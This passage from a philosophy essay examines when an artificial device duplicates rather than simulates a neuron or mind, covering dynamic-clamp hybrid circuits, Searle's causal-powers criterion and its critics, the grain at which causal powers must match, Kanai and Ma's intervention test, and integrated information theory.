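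*Trends and Challenges in Neuroengineering* reports that the team used both digital and analog model neurons. A digital program with electrodes could replace the missing cell as well as an analog circuit could.

### Does the program become a duplicate?

This is awkward for anyone who wants to say that programs only simulate. A digital model of a neuron is a numerical simulation, like a weather model, and on its own it makes nothing fire. Connected to a living cell, it helps to decide whether that cell fires. There are two ways to describe what has happened:

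- *Whole device*: the program, the amplifier and the electrode together duplicate the role of the missing part.
- *Interface only*: the amplifier and the electrode do all the physical work, and the program still only calculates.

The interface-only reading is partly right, because the calculation alone isn't enough to duplicate the missing part's role. If an experimenter records the living cell's voltage during a session, then unplugs the electrode and feeds the recording back to the program, the program goes through exactly the same steps as before, but no current enters a cell.

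But the amplifier and the electrode aren't enough either. If the experimenter changes only the number stored for the conductance, the living cell receives a different current and may fire differently. The computer stores that number as an electrical state, which is one of the causes of what the cell does. "Only calculates" is therefore misleading if it suggests that the calculation has no physical effects.

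A defender of the interface-only reading could point out that the amplifier supplies the energy, but a natural sodium channel doesn't power its own current either. Pumps in the membrane have already built up a difference in sodium concentration, and the channel opens a path for sodium to flow down it. The program plays roughly the same role as the channel, controlling a current that something else powers.

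The interface-only reading also has consequences its supporters would not want. Szűcs's analog neuron needed electrodes and an artificial synapse to affect the lobster's cells, so by the same reasoning it too would merely have been computing while the interface did the signalling. Living neurons also have something like an interface. Botulinum toxin stops many nerve endings from releasing their chemical signal, and a poisoned neuron can keep firing without affecting its muscle. It would be strange to conclude that only the nerve endings signal in a healthy animal.

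The whole-device reading avoids these problems, but it needs two restrictions. One is that the device, like the turnstile, must respond correctly to inputs nobody has tried. If an experimenter recorded the current from a successful dynamic-clamp session and injected it again the next day, the cell might fire as before. But if another neuron nudged the cell's voltage at an unexpected moment, the recorded current would stay the same, while a sodium channel or a dynamic clamp would adjust its current. The recording reproduces how the role was carried out on one occasion, as the fixed patterns in the hippocampus do.

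The same restriction covers speed. A weather program can take an hour or a week to calculate tomorrow's rain and still be an accurate simulation, but in a hybrid circuit the model's current is wrong if it arrives late. Reyes-Sanchez and Varona (2023) explain that this is one reason such circuits are hard to build, since the model has to run on the same timescale as the living cell and often has to match its voltage range too.

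The other restriction is that a device may duplicate only part of a process. If a weather model were connected to sprinklers in a theatre, so that they drenched the audience whenever the model calculated heavy rain over the stage, people would really get wet, and at the right times. But there would be no storm in the theatre, because a storm also involves moist air rising and cooling until water condenses out of it. The program and sprinklers would duplicate the wetting but only simulate the formation of the rain.

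Whether a neural device duplicates a process can likewise depend on the target kind. If the target kind is "inhibiting the relay neuron after it fires", then Le Masson's digital neuron and its electrode duplicated the process, because they actually inhibited the living cell at the right times and by the right amounts, just as a digitally timed pacemaker actually triggers heartbeats. If the target kind is "producing a spike across a cell membrane", the digital neuron did not duplicate the process, because its voltage was a number in memory and only the living cell produced spikes.

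The whole-device reading is correct for processes that consist in a part's effects on its neighbours, and the interface-only reading is a reasonable warning about processes that take place inside the part. Attaching an electrode makes the program one component of a larger system, which may duplicate some of what a neuron does, but it doesn't make the program itself a duplicate of a neuron.

After someone unplugs the electrode, neither the analog circuit nor the program can inhibit anything, but only the analog circuit still has a real voltage that rises and falls in spikes.

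## Having the same causal powers

A spinning titanium rotor pumps blood, though it is not organized like a heart. The rotor and the heart share a *causal power*, a capacity to bring about a certain effect in certain circumstances. Searle's criterion is that a duplicate must have the relevant causal powers of the original. This is easy to apply to pumps but harder to apply to brains, because nobody knows which of a brain's powers are relevant.

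### What Searle claimed

In his 1980 paper, Searle took it as an empirical fact that certain brain processes are enough to produce intentionality, the feature of beliefs and desires that makes them about things in the world. He inferred that any other mechanism that produced intentionality "must have causal powers equal to those of the brain". He called this a trivial consequence, and it is, because any system that produces intentionality, as brains do, must have the power to produce it.

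The criterion leaves open whether something without neurons could meet it. Searle wrote that Martians might have intentionality even if their brains were made of different stuff. He compared this to asking whether something with a chemistry different from chlorophyll's could carry out photosynthesis, and thought that only investigation could answer either question.

Biologists had found a candidate a few years earlier. *Halobacterium*, a microbe that lives in very salty water, has a purple protein that absorbs light without chlorophyll. The protein uses the light to push protons out of the cell, and the cell uses the protons flowing back in to make ATP, the molecule that powers much of its chemistry. Unlike plants, the microbe doesn't use the light to make sugar from carbon dioxide. Experiments can establish all this without settling whether the process counts as photosynthesis. That depends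 on whether the target kind is turning light into chemical energy or using light to make sugar.

Ten years later, in his Scientific American article *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle wrote that a system needs causal powers "(at least) equivalent" to the brain's to produce a mind. He gave the example of an electric motor, which must deliver at least as much power as a petrol engine to drive a car as fast, but doesn't have to burn anything. In his 1990 letter to The New York Review of Books, he compared airplanes with birds. Airplanes need the same capacity to overcome gravity, but not feathers.

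In the Scientific American article, Searle wrote that we don't know whether it is possible to build a thinking machine out of silicon chips or vacuum tubes. In 1980 he had no real objection to what he called the many mansions reply, which says that engineers will eventually build devices with whatever processes intentionality depends on. He complained only that this reply abandons the original claim of strong AI, which was about programs.

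### Water pipes in place of neurons

Some of Searle's critics asked him to imagine a program that simulates a Chinese speaker's brain as she reads a story and answers questions about it. The program reproduces the whole sequence of neuron firings at the synapses, the junctions between neurons. The critics asked what the program could be missing if her brain understands the story.

Searle replied by imagining a system of water pipes in which each connection corresponds to a synapse in the Chinese speaker's brain. A man who knows no Chinese operates the valves. When he receives Chinese symbols, he looks up in a rule book which valves to open and close, and after he has made all the right "firings", the answer comes out at the far end. Searle thought it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understood Chinese. He concluded that a system can have the form of the brain's activity without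 its power to produce understanding.

Cocaine interferes with the brain's reabsorption of noradrenaline. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Searle imagines modeling this by arranging beer cans in the pattern of the synapses and bombarding them with ping-pong balls in the pattern of the noradrenaline, as accurately as anyone likes. He says that no neurobiologist would seriously believe that the cans must therefore be feeling a cocaine high.

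Both examples show that copying a pattern can fail to reproduce many of the original's causal powers. An injection of noradrenaline raises a patient's blood pressure, and a ping-pong ball doesn't. People who simulate brains can accept this, because the dispute is about the power to produce understanding or experience. Searle offers no test for that power that the pipes or the cans fail, and relies instead on the reader to find it absurd that they could have it.

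The pipes are also a flawed answer to Chalmers. In a brain, firing neurons help make other neurons fire. In Searle's system, the man follows a rule book to move the valves, so the water in one pipe may not affect the next valve. If the book only lists valve movements in order, the pipes go through the right sequence of states without having the brain's causal topology. Chalmers can then agree with Searle that the pipes understand nothing.

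The system would be a counterexample to the organization criterion only if each valve responded to the flow from its neighbours, either mechanically or because the man checked the flow before moving the valve. The effects of jamming a valve would then have to spread as the effects of a damaged synapse do in a brain. Many people will still say that such a system understands nothing, but they would have to answer Chalmers's argument about gradual replacement, which applies to it.

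### What a causal power is

Fragility is a simple example of a power. A fragile glass would break if dropped on a stone floor, and it is fragile even while it sits on a shelf. Likewise, an artificial heart has the power to pump blood even while it is still in its packaging. Listing a thing's powers means stating what it *would* do in various circumstances, including some that never arise.

The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker argued in 1980 that a property is the property it is because of what it contributes to the powers of the things that have it. This contribution often depends on other properties. A knife-shaped piece of steel of the right size can cut wood, but a knife-shaped piece of butter can't. So the shape contributes to the power to cut wood if the thing also has a suitable size and material.

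Shoemaker and Jessica Wilson later used powers to explain how a specific property realizes a more general one. On their *subset view*, the powers the general property gives a thing are some of the powers the specific property gives it. Suppose a pigeon has learned to peck at anything red. Either a scarlet tile or a crimson one can make it peck, because both are red. Being scarlet also gives a tile powers that being red alone doesn't, such as the power to match a scarlet curtain.

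Likewise, a blood pump needs only powers that a heart and a titanium rotor share. It does not need the heart's power to thicken with exercise or the rotor's power to float in a magnetic field.

If P(x) is the set of all of x's powers, and P(K) is the set of powers that define the target kind K, the criterion can be written like this:

y duplicates x as a K if P(K) ⊆ P(x) and P(K) ⊆ P(y)

The symbol ⊆ means "is included in". The original and the copy may each have any number of further powers. This version, which requires the *defining powers*, has a stricter and a looser rival:

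- *All powers*: the copy must be able to do everything the original can do.
- *One effect*: the copy must be able to produce some particular effect of the original.

The version that requires all the same causal powers counts only perfect copies as duplicates. If Shoemaker is right about properties, this is true by definition, because things with all the same powers have all the same properties. Even a donor's heart would fail to duplicate the patient's own, because it would provoke her immune system. This objection is decisive, but Searle never held that version. An electric motor can't produce exhaust fumes as a petrol engine does, and he didn't count that against the motor.

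The one-effect version is often too loose. A helium balloon can overcome gravity as well as a bird can, but it floats instead of generating lift with wings, so it duplicates staying up but not winged flight. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made a similar point about Searle's example of lactation in a commentary published alongside the 1980 paper. He wrote that milk is a substance with certain physical and chemical properties, and that nothing prevents people from producing it by a process quite unlike a mammal's. Such a process could produce real milk without duplicating lactation.

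Sometimes the power to produce one effect also defines the target kind. If the kind is "whatever causes consciousness", any system that can cause consciousness belongs to it. Searle usually has this kind in mind when he writes about the brain's powers, and it makes his criterion hard to use.

### The charge that the criterion is empty

In his letter to The New York Review of Books, Searle says that any system that causes consciousness must share with brains the power to cause it, and adds, "I hope that sounds tautological, because it is." This criterion looks like the explanation a medical student gives in a play by Molière, that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. We can't use a tautology to determine whether silicon or beer cans have the power to cause consciousness.

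Critics had been pressing Searle on this since 1980. Donald Walter, a brain researcher, complained in another of the commentaries that Searle kept invoking causal powers without saying what they were. John Marshall thought Searle had conceded the argument by being open to other materials. To recognize a silicon mind, Marshall argued, Searle would have to describe what it had in common with a carbon one, and that description would have to be abstract, leaving the material out. This doesn't follow quite as easily as Marshall thought, since a description can leave out carbon and still mention voltages or chemical reactions, but Searle did not supply such a description.

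The biologist John Maynard Smith, whose book review had prompted Searle's letter, asked in his reply in The New York Review of Books what consciousness depends on if it depends neither on what the units are nor on how they are arranged. Searle could have answered that it depends on both, as cutting wood depends on both a tool's shape and its material. He would still have had to say which features of the units matter.

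Searle answered that the tautology becomes interesting when combined with his claim that running a program is not enough to guarantee a mind. Together they imply that a machine with a mind needs something besides its program. But only the claim about programs, which Searle supports with the Chinese room argument, rules anything out. Someone who rejects that argument can accept the causal-powers criterion and still hold that the right program gives a machine the powers it needs.

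Searle also admitted in 1980 that he didn't know how the brain produces mental states and that apparently nobody else did either. In Scientific American, he pointed out that the known mechanisms are specific. For example, certain kinds of thirst occur when angiotensin II, a small chain of amino acids, acts on neurons in the hypothalamus.

That specificity is weak evidence about what other systems would need, because a detailed account of how one system produces an effect doesn't show which details another system could do without. The heart's contraction also depends on particular proteins, but a titanium device can take over its pumping without any of them.

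Whitmer, in *Intentionality, Artificial Intelligence and the Causal Powers of the Brain*, tried to make the criterion more specific on Searle's behalf. He proposed that a system has the brain's causal powers if its parts can work in the same mechanistic way as the brain's parts, or an analogous one. Since the brain's parts act on one another through biochemical electrical currents, he concluded that the parts of any other system with the same intentional states must interact electrically too.

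Like Chalmers, he imagined replacing every neuron with a chip, and he thought Searle would accept that the person's intentional states could survive. A program that only described what the chips did would not have those states. In a note, he classed the chips as analog devices, because their electrical operation is analogous to the electrochemical operation of neurons.

Whitmer then concedes that magnetic or optical interactions might work as well as electrical ones. This makes the proposal more plausible but removes most of its content, because electricity is no longer one of the relevant powers. The proposal now requires only that the parts affect one another in the right way, by whatever physical means, which is close to Chalmers's criterion. To exclude digital computers that only run programs, Whitmer says it is an empirical question whether they have powers like the brain's, which was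 also Searle's starting point.

The charge that the causal-powers criterion is empty does not hold for every kind of target. Physiologists could say what the circulation needs without mentioning artificial hearts, and surgeons could then check whether a device supplied it. They could also discover that their list of needs was incomplete, as they did when an early pump moved blood well but destroyed the red cells. The criterion is informative in this case because people can find out which powers matter by changing one feature at a time and watching what happens to the patient.

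Experience is much harder to investigate in this way. Searle thought we could test whether silicon could duplicate the electrochemical basis of intentionality in a damaged brain. But if the chips do everything the old neurons did to produce speech, the patient's reports will be the same whether or not she feels anything, as with Chalmers's switch. Her doctors can test whether the chips have the power to make her ask for water, but they can't test whether the chips also make her feel thirst.

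Dennett traced the disagreement to different views of what the brain produces. In his 1980 commentary, he wrote that most people in AI would say it produces something like *control*, which means governing the body's responses to what the senses take in. Searle thought it produced intentionality and treated appropriate behaviour only as evidence of that, so the two views give different target kinds. An engineer can test whether a machine has the power to control a body, and some computers plainly have part of that power.

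Dennett also mocked Searle for treating intentionality as a substance that the brain secretes, as the pancreas secretes insulin. Pylyshyn asked whether chemists might measure it in brain tissue. Searle replied that intentionality consists of states, processes and events, not a fluid, and that the brain both causes them and realizes them in its structure.

This is a good reply to the joke, but on the subset view it has a consequence that Searle would not have liked. If the brain realizes a belief that it is raining, the belief's powers are some of the brain's powers, such as the power to make someone fetch an umbrella. On Shoemaker's account of properties, a silicon system with all the powers of that belief would have the belief, without needing a further power to *produce* it. Searle could avoid this conclusion by arguing that there is more to a belief than what it does.

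### Running computers have causal powers too

In 1980 Searle wrote that a program's formal properties have no causal powers by themselves, except the power to produce the program's next stage when the machine is running. Cole objected in a 1994 essay on the causal powers of CPUs, the processors that carry out a computer's instructions. Rules on paper do nothing, but a running computer is a physical system that can operate a printer or, in a dynamic clamp, help make a living neuron fire.

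Searle had already addressed a version of this objection in Scientific American, in a reply to the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland. They compared the Chinese room to a dark room in which someone shakes a bar magnet, sees no light, and concludes that light can't be electromagnetic. Later research showed that light is electromagnetic radiation, and the Churchlands suggested that future research might also show that meaning consists of symbol manipulation.

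Searle replied that electromagnetic radiation has physical powers that research can discover, whereas 0s and 1s, considered as symbols, have none. He granted that the hardware does have powers. His own computers gave off heat and a hum, and he saw no logical reason they couldn't also give off consciousness, though he thought this was scientifically out of the question. But any such consciousness would come from the machine's physics, and according to strong AI the physics doesn't matter.

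This overlooks the powers that a machine has because of how its physical parts are organized. A calculator's power to answer 17 + 26 with 43 is a power of a physical device, but unlike the calculator's warmth, it belongs to anything with the same organization, whatever that thing is made of.

In Shoemaker's example, a knife-shaped object must be made of a hard material such as steel to cut wood, but it could be made of almost any solid and still fit the knife's sheath. Searle thought that having a mind was more like cutting wood, and Chalmers thinks it is more like fitting the sheath. Cutting wood and fitting a sheath are both powers of physical objects, so the fact that abstract symbols have no physical powers doesn't favour either view.

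Searle also argued in 1980 that any other powers a computer has are irrelevant to its program, because we can always run the same program on something that obviously lacks them. This argument works for powers such as producing heat, humming or pumping. But if understanding comes from organization, then anything with the right organization has it, even water pipes, however unlikely that seems. Saying that the pipes "obviously" lack it assumes the answer. Cole's objection therefore removes one reason to deny that computers have the relevant powers, but it doesn't show that they do.

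### A brain that needs help

Pylyshyn found it astonishing that, on Searle's view, a person whose neurons were each replaced by a chip would probably go on talking as before but no longer mean anything. He asked where the right stuff was supposed to be, suggesting candidates such as groups of cells, single neurons, protein molecules and atoms. Whichever level Searle named, he said, someone could simulate it perfectly well in the wrong stuff.

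Searle answered that he had never claimed to prove that chips couldn't have intentionality, only that they couldn't have it just because they ran a program. This corrects Pylyshyn's reading but doesn't answer his question about the level. The misreading is partly Searle's fault, because in the same paper he had called stones, toilet paper, wind and water pipes "the wrong kind of stuff". He later called the claim that such things lack the brain's powers empirical, but he cited no experiment.

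Haugeland's commentary raised the problem of which part of a system must have the causal powers. He imagined a woman who speaks Chinese and whose neurons have a thin coating that stops them from firing. A demon who knows only English compensates by stimulating the neurons as if they had fired. Haugeland argued that the woman would still understand Chinese, although her neurons have lost the right causal powers and the demon who now has them doesn't understand Chinese.

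Searle replied that her neurons still have the right powers and only need some help. He said that if someone has to wake him in the morning by massaging his head, it doesn't follow that his brain lacks the capacity for consciousness. He was partly right, because the coated neurons can still respond to stimulation. But they can no longer stimulate one another, and the demon supplies that missing power. The woman's neurons and the demon have all the relevant powers only together. The criterion therefore has to apply to the whole system, and the demon's ignorance of Chinese is no more relevant than a single neuron's.

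Searle added that a simulation will reproduce the brain's effects if it works at a low enough level to reproduce their causes rather than just describe them. By this standard, a chip that triggered the next neuron could replace the demon, but a program that only calculated which neuron would fire next could not. He did not specify how low the level must be.

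## How finely causal powers must match

Searle did not specify the level at which causal powers must match. For a nerve cell, it could be anywhere from the timing of its spikes to the chemistry of its proteins. Choosing a level means choosing a *grain*, which is how finely one distinguishes the states and effects of two systems when comparing them.

### A ladder of grains for a nerve cell

A copy of a neuron may match the original at one level of detail but not at a finer one. Experimenters can find where the match fails by making the same change to both and comparing the results. The levels below run from coarse to fine.

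- *Spike times*: the copy fires when the neuron fires. An experimenter can inject a steady current into the neuron, give the copy an equivalent input, and compare the spikes. A copy that replays a recording will fail because it keeps firing as before.
- *Membrane voltage*: the copy also has the neuron's voltage between spikes. A current too weak to cause a spike still raises a neuron's voltage by a few millivolts. A copy could get every spike right by adding up its inputs in some other way and yet have no such voltage for an electrode to measure.
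- *Separate conductances*: the copy's voltage results from distinct currents, as a neuron's results from sodium, potassium and other channels. Tetrodotoxin blocks many sodium channels and leaves the potassium channels working. If a copy generates the whole voltage curve with a single mechanism, it has no sodium part to switch off.
- *Ions and transmitters*: the copy moves real ions and releases the chemicals that neurons use to signal. An experimenter can test the ions by adding potassium to the fluid outside. At body temperature, potassium stops flowing on balance at a voltage of about 61.5 × log₁₀(outside concentration ÷ inside concentration) millivolts. With 4 units outside and 140 inside, that is −95 millivolts. Doubling the outside concentration changes it to about −76, which brings many neurons closer to firing. A copy with a fixed setting for this voltage doesn't respond.
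- *Molecules*: the copy has the same proteins and energy supply. In Hodgkin and Huxley's equations, cooling the cell by 10 degrees makes its channels open and close three times more slowly, so its spikes last longer. Cyanide cuts off most of the cell's energy, its pumps stop, and the differences in ion concentration run down. A copy that runs on a battery is unaffected by cyanide.

Failing one of these tests doesn't always matter. A brain rarely encounters cyanide, for example. But potassium outside the cells can rise to about three times its normal level during a seizure, so anyone who wants to duplicate how neurons behave in epilepsy can't ignore it.

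### Arguments for a coarse grain

No two people have the same number of neurons or the same connections, and a person's brain replaces most of its proteins within months. We don't take these differences as reasons to doubt that two people can both see, or that a person still remembers her school. So seeing and remembering must tolerate many small differences in the brain.

In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder measured this kind of tolerance in a much simpler system. They simulated about 20 million versions of a three-cell model of the lobster's pyloric circuit, varying the conductances and the strength of the synapses. More than 400,000 versions produced a rhythm like that of living lobsters, sometimes with very different settings, so neurons with different conductances can evidently produce matching voltages.

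This tolerance has limits. When Lamont Tang, Marder and their colleagues warmed the pyloric circuits of crabs, the rhythm kept its normal pattern up to about 23 °C. Above that, it broke down in different ways in different animals. Two circuits that look the same in ordinary conditions can therefore respond differently to an intervention. Ordinary differences between brains also fall within a narrow range, since all brains consist of living neurons, so we can learn little from them about a copy made of something else.

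In *Microcognition* (1989), the philosopher Andy Clark proposed comparing systems at a level of detail between everyday psychology and biology. Under his *microfunctionalism*, having a mind depends on how the many simple units of a network turn inputs into outputs and how they connect. Two systems with the same beliefs and behaviour might differ in these ways, but the units could be made of anything. Clark drew on the artificial neural networks of the 1980s, which could recognize patterns and still worked fairly well after losing some units. Because their units were far simpler than neurons, these networks are good evidence that pattern recognition doesn't need finer biological detail, but they aren't evidence about experience.

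Cognitive scientists routinely work at a coarse grain. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins* (2025) traces much of their field to the idea that the best explanations of intelligent behaviour are often found at higher levels of abstraction. But an explanation can leave out a detail that the process depends on. For example, a good account of chess strategy doesn't mention oxygen, even though grandmasters need it to play.

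William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale (1999) argued that philosophers mistakenly compare mental states and brain states at different levels of detail. Philosophers often say that humans and octopuses share a mental state, such as hunger, although their brain states are quite different. This describes hunger coarsely and the brain finely. Described finely, human and octopus hunger also differ, because the two animals seek food in different ways. Neuroscientists, for their part, often describe brains coarsely enough to identify corresponding areas in monkeys and humans, and they use experiments on monkeys to work out what the human areas do.

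Bechtel and Mundale's point applies equally to copies of neurons. Someone who says a device has "the same signalling in a completely different mechanism" may be using a coarse grain for the signalling and a fine one for the mechanism. Their evidence from brain mapping shows that scientists can usefully compare both at a coarse grain, but not that a coarse grain is always the right one.

### Arguments for a fine grain

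Rosa Cao argued in 2022 that what a part has to do limits what it can be made of, and that neuroscientists keep discovering new things neurons do. For example, some neurons release nitric oxide, a gas that passes through membranes and affects nearby cells whether or not they share a synapse with the neuron. Neurons also respond to hormones and change the number of their own receptors. A chip that only exchanged spikes would leave all this out, so it would not preserve a neuron's full causal role.

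Her argument implies that neuron replacement is much harder than it sounds, but doesn't rule it out. Engineers could add a nitric oxide sensor to the chip, and once all the neurons were chips, a radio signal could replace the gas while preserving the pattern of effects inside the brain. This leaves open the original question of whether anything important would be lost with the gas.

Peter Godfrey-Smith puts more weight on the physical processes. In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016), he emphasizes that metabolism happens at the scale of nanometres, in water, where heat constantly knocks molecules about. He also points to the large-scale electrical rhythms of brains. Some experimental evidence suggests that such rhythms have effects. In 2011 Costas Anastassiou and colleagues applied weak electric fields to slices of rat cortex and found that the fields shifted the timing of spikes. A copy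 with all the right connections but no such fields could therefore get some spikes wrong, even at the coarsest grain.

In *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2025), Ned Block distinguishes the computational roles of brain processes from the biological mechanisms that carry them out. If the roles matter, a sophisticated AI system may be a better candidate for consciousness than a simple animal, but if the mechanisms below the level of computation matter, the animal is the better candidate. Nobody seriously doubts that people are conscious, but they have both the roles and the mechanisms, so their case can't show which is necessary.

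Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, defends biological naturalism, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* summarizes as the claim that consciousness needs an organic, living substrate. One reason to take this claim seriously is that metabolism may affect spikes directly. Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels proposed in 2023 that neurons sometimes fire to use up surplus energy that would otherwise lead to harmful oxygen compounds. Their proposal is based on modelling and remains a hypothesis. If it is right, a battery-powered copy would not need those spikes to use up surplus energy, though its designers could add them. That would be a reason to include metabolism in an account of when neurons fire, but connecting metabolism with experience would take a further argument.

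Anaesthetics don't provide that argument. A small change at the molecular level can remove experience altogether, but anaesthetics also change how neurons fire, so they don't separate the two grains. To separate them, an experiment would have to alter the molecules and leave the firing unchanged. The subject's reports would then stay the same whatever happened to her experience, as with Chalmers's switch.

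This obstacle doesn't arise for every target kind. If the kind is "making a muscle contract", researchers can stimulate the muscle with an electrode and see that it contracts without the motor neuron's metabolism.

For consciousness, the choice of grain can greatly change the answer. *From cacophony to hierarchy* includes a statistical model that combines evidence about a system with a person's confidence that consciousness depends on one grain or another. For current language models, it gives probabilities of consciousness from below 0.01 to about 0.8. According to the paper, this range shows how much the result depends on the assumptions, including the choice of grain, and is not a measurement.

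### Kanai and Ma's intervention test

Kanai and Ma try to define "the same organization" exactly without committing to one level of detail. They first sort a system's physical states into groups. A grouping is acceptable only if the present group, together with the input and any intervention, determines the next group.

A counter might go from 0 to 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 0. Sorting its states into even and odd works because the two always alternate. Sorting them into low (0 and 1) and high (2 and 3) doesn't, because 0 leads to another low number but 1 leads to a high one.

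This condition excludes some ways of describing a neuron. Sorting its states into "spiking" and "silent" fails because a silent neuron may be at −70 millivolts or at −56, and a small input may make it fire at −56 but not at −70. Voltage alone also fails, because during a spike the neuron passes through −20 millivolts on the way up and on the way down, and the state of its channels determines which way it goes next. A description that includes both voltage and channel states predicts the next state fairly well, as long as temperature, energy supply and ion concentrations stay constant. If an experimenter may change those too, the states have to be divided more finely.

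The right grain therefore depends partly on which interventions count. Kanai and Ma count only those that belong to a system's own physical organization and way of operating. It is unclear whether cooling or poisoning a neuron would qualify.

The groups must also be the system's own, as intrinsic realization requires. A copy then has the same organization as the original if its groups, inputs, interventions and measurements can be paired with the original's so that the same intervention always leads to the same response.

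Kanai and Ma illustrate the test with a system that has two internal variables, x and y. Each is 0 or 1, and so is the input u. At every step the system follows these rules:

next x = y

next y = x ⊕ u

The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 if the two values differ and 0 otherwise. The output is x. If both variables start at 0 and a single 1 comes in, a 1 appears in the output two steps later and at every other step after that.

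An engineer could build this system in three ways. A *recurrent* version has one memory cell for x and one for y, and overwrites them at each step. An *unfolded* version has separate parts for each step (x₀ and y₀, x₁ and y₁, and so on up to some limit), and signals only travel forward. A *lookup table* stores the correct output for every possible history of inputs. Up to the unfolded version's limit, all three give the same outputs for the same inputs.

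Suppose a 1 comes in at step 0 and another at step 5, and the engineer forces y to stay at 0 from step 3. In the unfolded version, she forces only the part y₃. The outputs are then as follows:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, undisturbed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Recurrent, y forced to 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unfolded, y₃ forced to 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

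In the recurrent version, the same cell serves as y at every step, so blocking it silences the system permanently. In the unfolded version, blocking y₃ stops the old echo, but a different part handles the input that arrives at step 5, and the output recovers at step 7. To imitate the damage to the recurrent version, the engineer would have to block y₃, y₄, y₅ and all the later ones. The lookup table contains nothing that corresponds to y. The engineer can change a stored answer, but that affects only the input history it belongs to.

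The test therefore distinguishes systems with identical outputs, regardless of what they are made of. A recurrent version made of relays would pass, as would one made of transistors. Whether the difference in causal structure matters depends on the target kind. All three systems duplicate the production of these outputs, but only the recurrent one duplicates how a lasting part carries the echo forward. Kanai and Ma leave open whether consciousness requires such lasting parts.

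Kanai and Ma have worked out the mathematics only for systems that move in separate steps, have a finite number of states and involve no chance. A neuron's voltage, however, changes continuously, and its channels open and close partly at random. Kanai and Ma's approximate version, for copies that don't match perfectly, guarantees that a small mismatch in organization makes only a small difference to consciousness, but it does so by assuming that consciousness isn't highly sensitive to such mismatches. Neurons are sometimes very sensitive to small differences, since a fraction of a millivolt near the firing threshold can determine whether a spike occurs.

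Several groupings of the same system can also pass the test, and Kanai and Ma have no rule for choosing among them. They call this the *grain-selection problem*.

### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory has a rule for choosing the relevant grain, or size of unit, but it applies only to consciousness. The theory's central quantity, integrated information, measures roughly how much a system as a whole constrains its own past and future states, beyond what its parts would do if someone cut the connections between them. In principle, a researcher calculates this for every candidate set of physical units, such as molecules, neurons or groups of neurons. Under the theory's *exclusion postulate*, only the set with the highest value counts, which rules out overlapping sets and other grains.

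In practice, researchers can do the full calculation only for tiny networks, because the number of possibilities grows exponentially with network size. These networks typically have three to six units, each either on or off (Albantakis, 2025, *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*).

*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* describes three networks that each count eight inputs before switching on an output, like a tollbooth that opens after eight coins. They go through the same cycle of overall states, but the theory assigns them different cause–effect structures. The structures can differ because how the units affect one another depends on how they encode the count. In ordinary binary, the unit for the last digit flips with every coin, regardless of the other two units. In another standard code, where only one digit changes at a time, the last digit's next value depends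 only on the other two digits. Chalmers could agree that the networks' organization differs, because his causal topology includes a rule for how each part changes state.

In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) compared small networks of on–off units with a basic stored-program computer that simulated them completely. According to integrated information theory, the computer did not share the simulated network's experience, whichever function that network performed. They concluded that a computer could possibly simulate even the neurons in a human brain without having the person's experience.

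The reason is that the next state of each transistor in a computer depends on only a tiny part of the rest of the machine, as Murray Shanahan explains in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015). According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a computer would therefore probably divide into many parts without any meaningful causal structure, whatever software it ran. A program may store a number for each neuron, but the theory applies to the physical units that hold and update the numbers, and those units don't affect one another as the neurons do.

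In *Consciousness*, Tononi and Christof Koch compare this with a simulated giant star, which doesn't bend space-time around the computer. The comparison has the same weakness as the simulated storm example, because it helps only if consciousness resembles mass, which the rest of their theory has to establish.

*What we are is more than what we do* accepts that, under the theory, a silicon brain would be conscious if its physical parts affected one another much as a natural brain's do. Such a brain could fail the ladder's cooling and cyanide tests, while a program that correctly calculated the effects of cooling and cyanide still wouldn't qualify as conscious. The theory can't be placed at a single rung because its criterion is the physical wiring, not the amount of biological detail.

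Findlay and colleagues derived their result from integrated information theory, so the result is only as strong as the theory. Critics doubt that anyone could test it. If an unfolded network gives exactly the same answers as a recurrent one, no report or other behaviour could show that the recurrent network is conscious and the unfolded one isn't. Albantakis replies that healthy adults know from their own experience that their reports are accurate, and that researchers should test the theory on them. That is a reasonable way to study which brain processes accompany experience in people, but it provides much less support for a verdict about computers, which differ from people in their wiring, materials and almost everything else.

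Kanai and Ma also question the choice of units. Units that combine many hardware variables might capture a computer's own dynamics more easily than transistors, which are the obvious parts to an engineer. Integrated information theory could in principle use such units too. The deeper disagreement is about the exclusion postulate. Without it, a computer could have one organization at the scale of its transistors and another at the scale of the brain it simulates, and the second might support experience regardless of the first. Kanai and Ma claim that the case against a conscious simulation depends on exclusion, but not that exclusion is false.

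## Having the same physical quantities

Kanai and Ma's test compares the pattern in which two systems' states follow one another, regardless of what those states physically are. The quantities criterion also requires the same physical quantities to change, so a duplicate must have changes in pressure where the original did, and changes in voltage where the original did. A simulation may represent one quantity with another, as a hospital monitor uses the height of a line to represent the pressure in a patient's artery, or it may encode the values in digits.

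By this criterion a weather model fails and an artificial heart passes, as anyone with a pressure gauge could check.

### Materials in experiments and simulations

Philosophers of science arrived at a similar idea by asking how experiments differ from simulations. In *A tale of two methods*, Winsberg (2008) imagines two physicists who study how a pair of fluids interact at supersonic speeds. One sends shock waves through a tank of fluid, and the other runs a program. Both may want to learn about jets of gas near black holes, which neither can reach. In that case, the tank, like the program, is a model of what they want to understand.

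In 2002, Francesco Guala developed an idea of Herbert Simon's into a better way to distinguish experiments from simulations. The tank resembles the jet materially, because "the same material causes" are at work in both. Each contains fluids that have densities, flow past each other and exert viscous forces. The computer resembles the jet only formally, because its states can represent the jet's states but nothing in it flows. For Guala, the tank study is an experiment and the computer study is a simulation because only the tank materially resembles the jet. Mary Morgan added that experiments therefore support conclusions about the world more strongly than simulations do.

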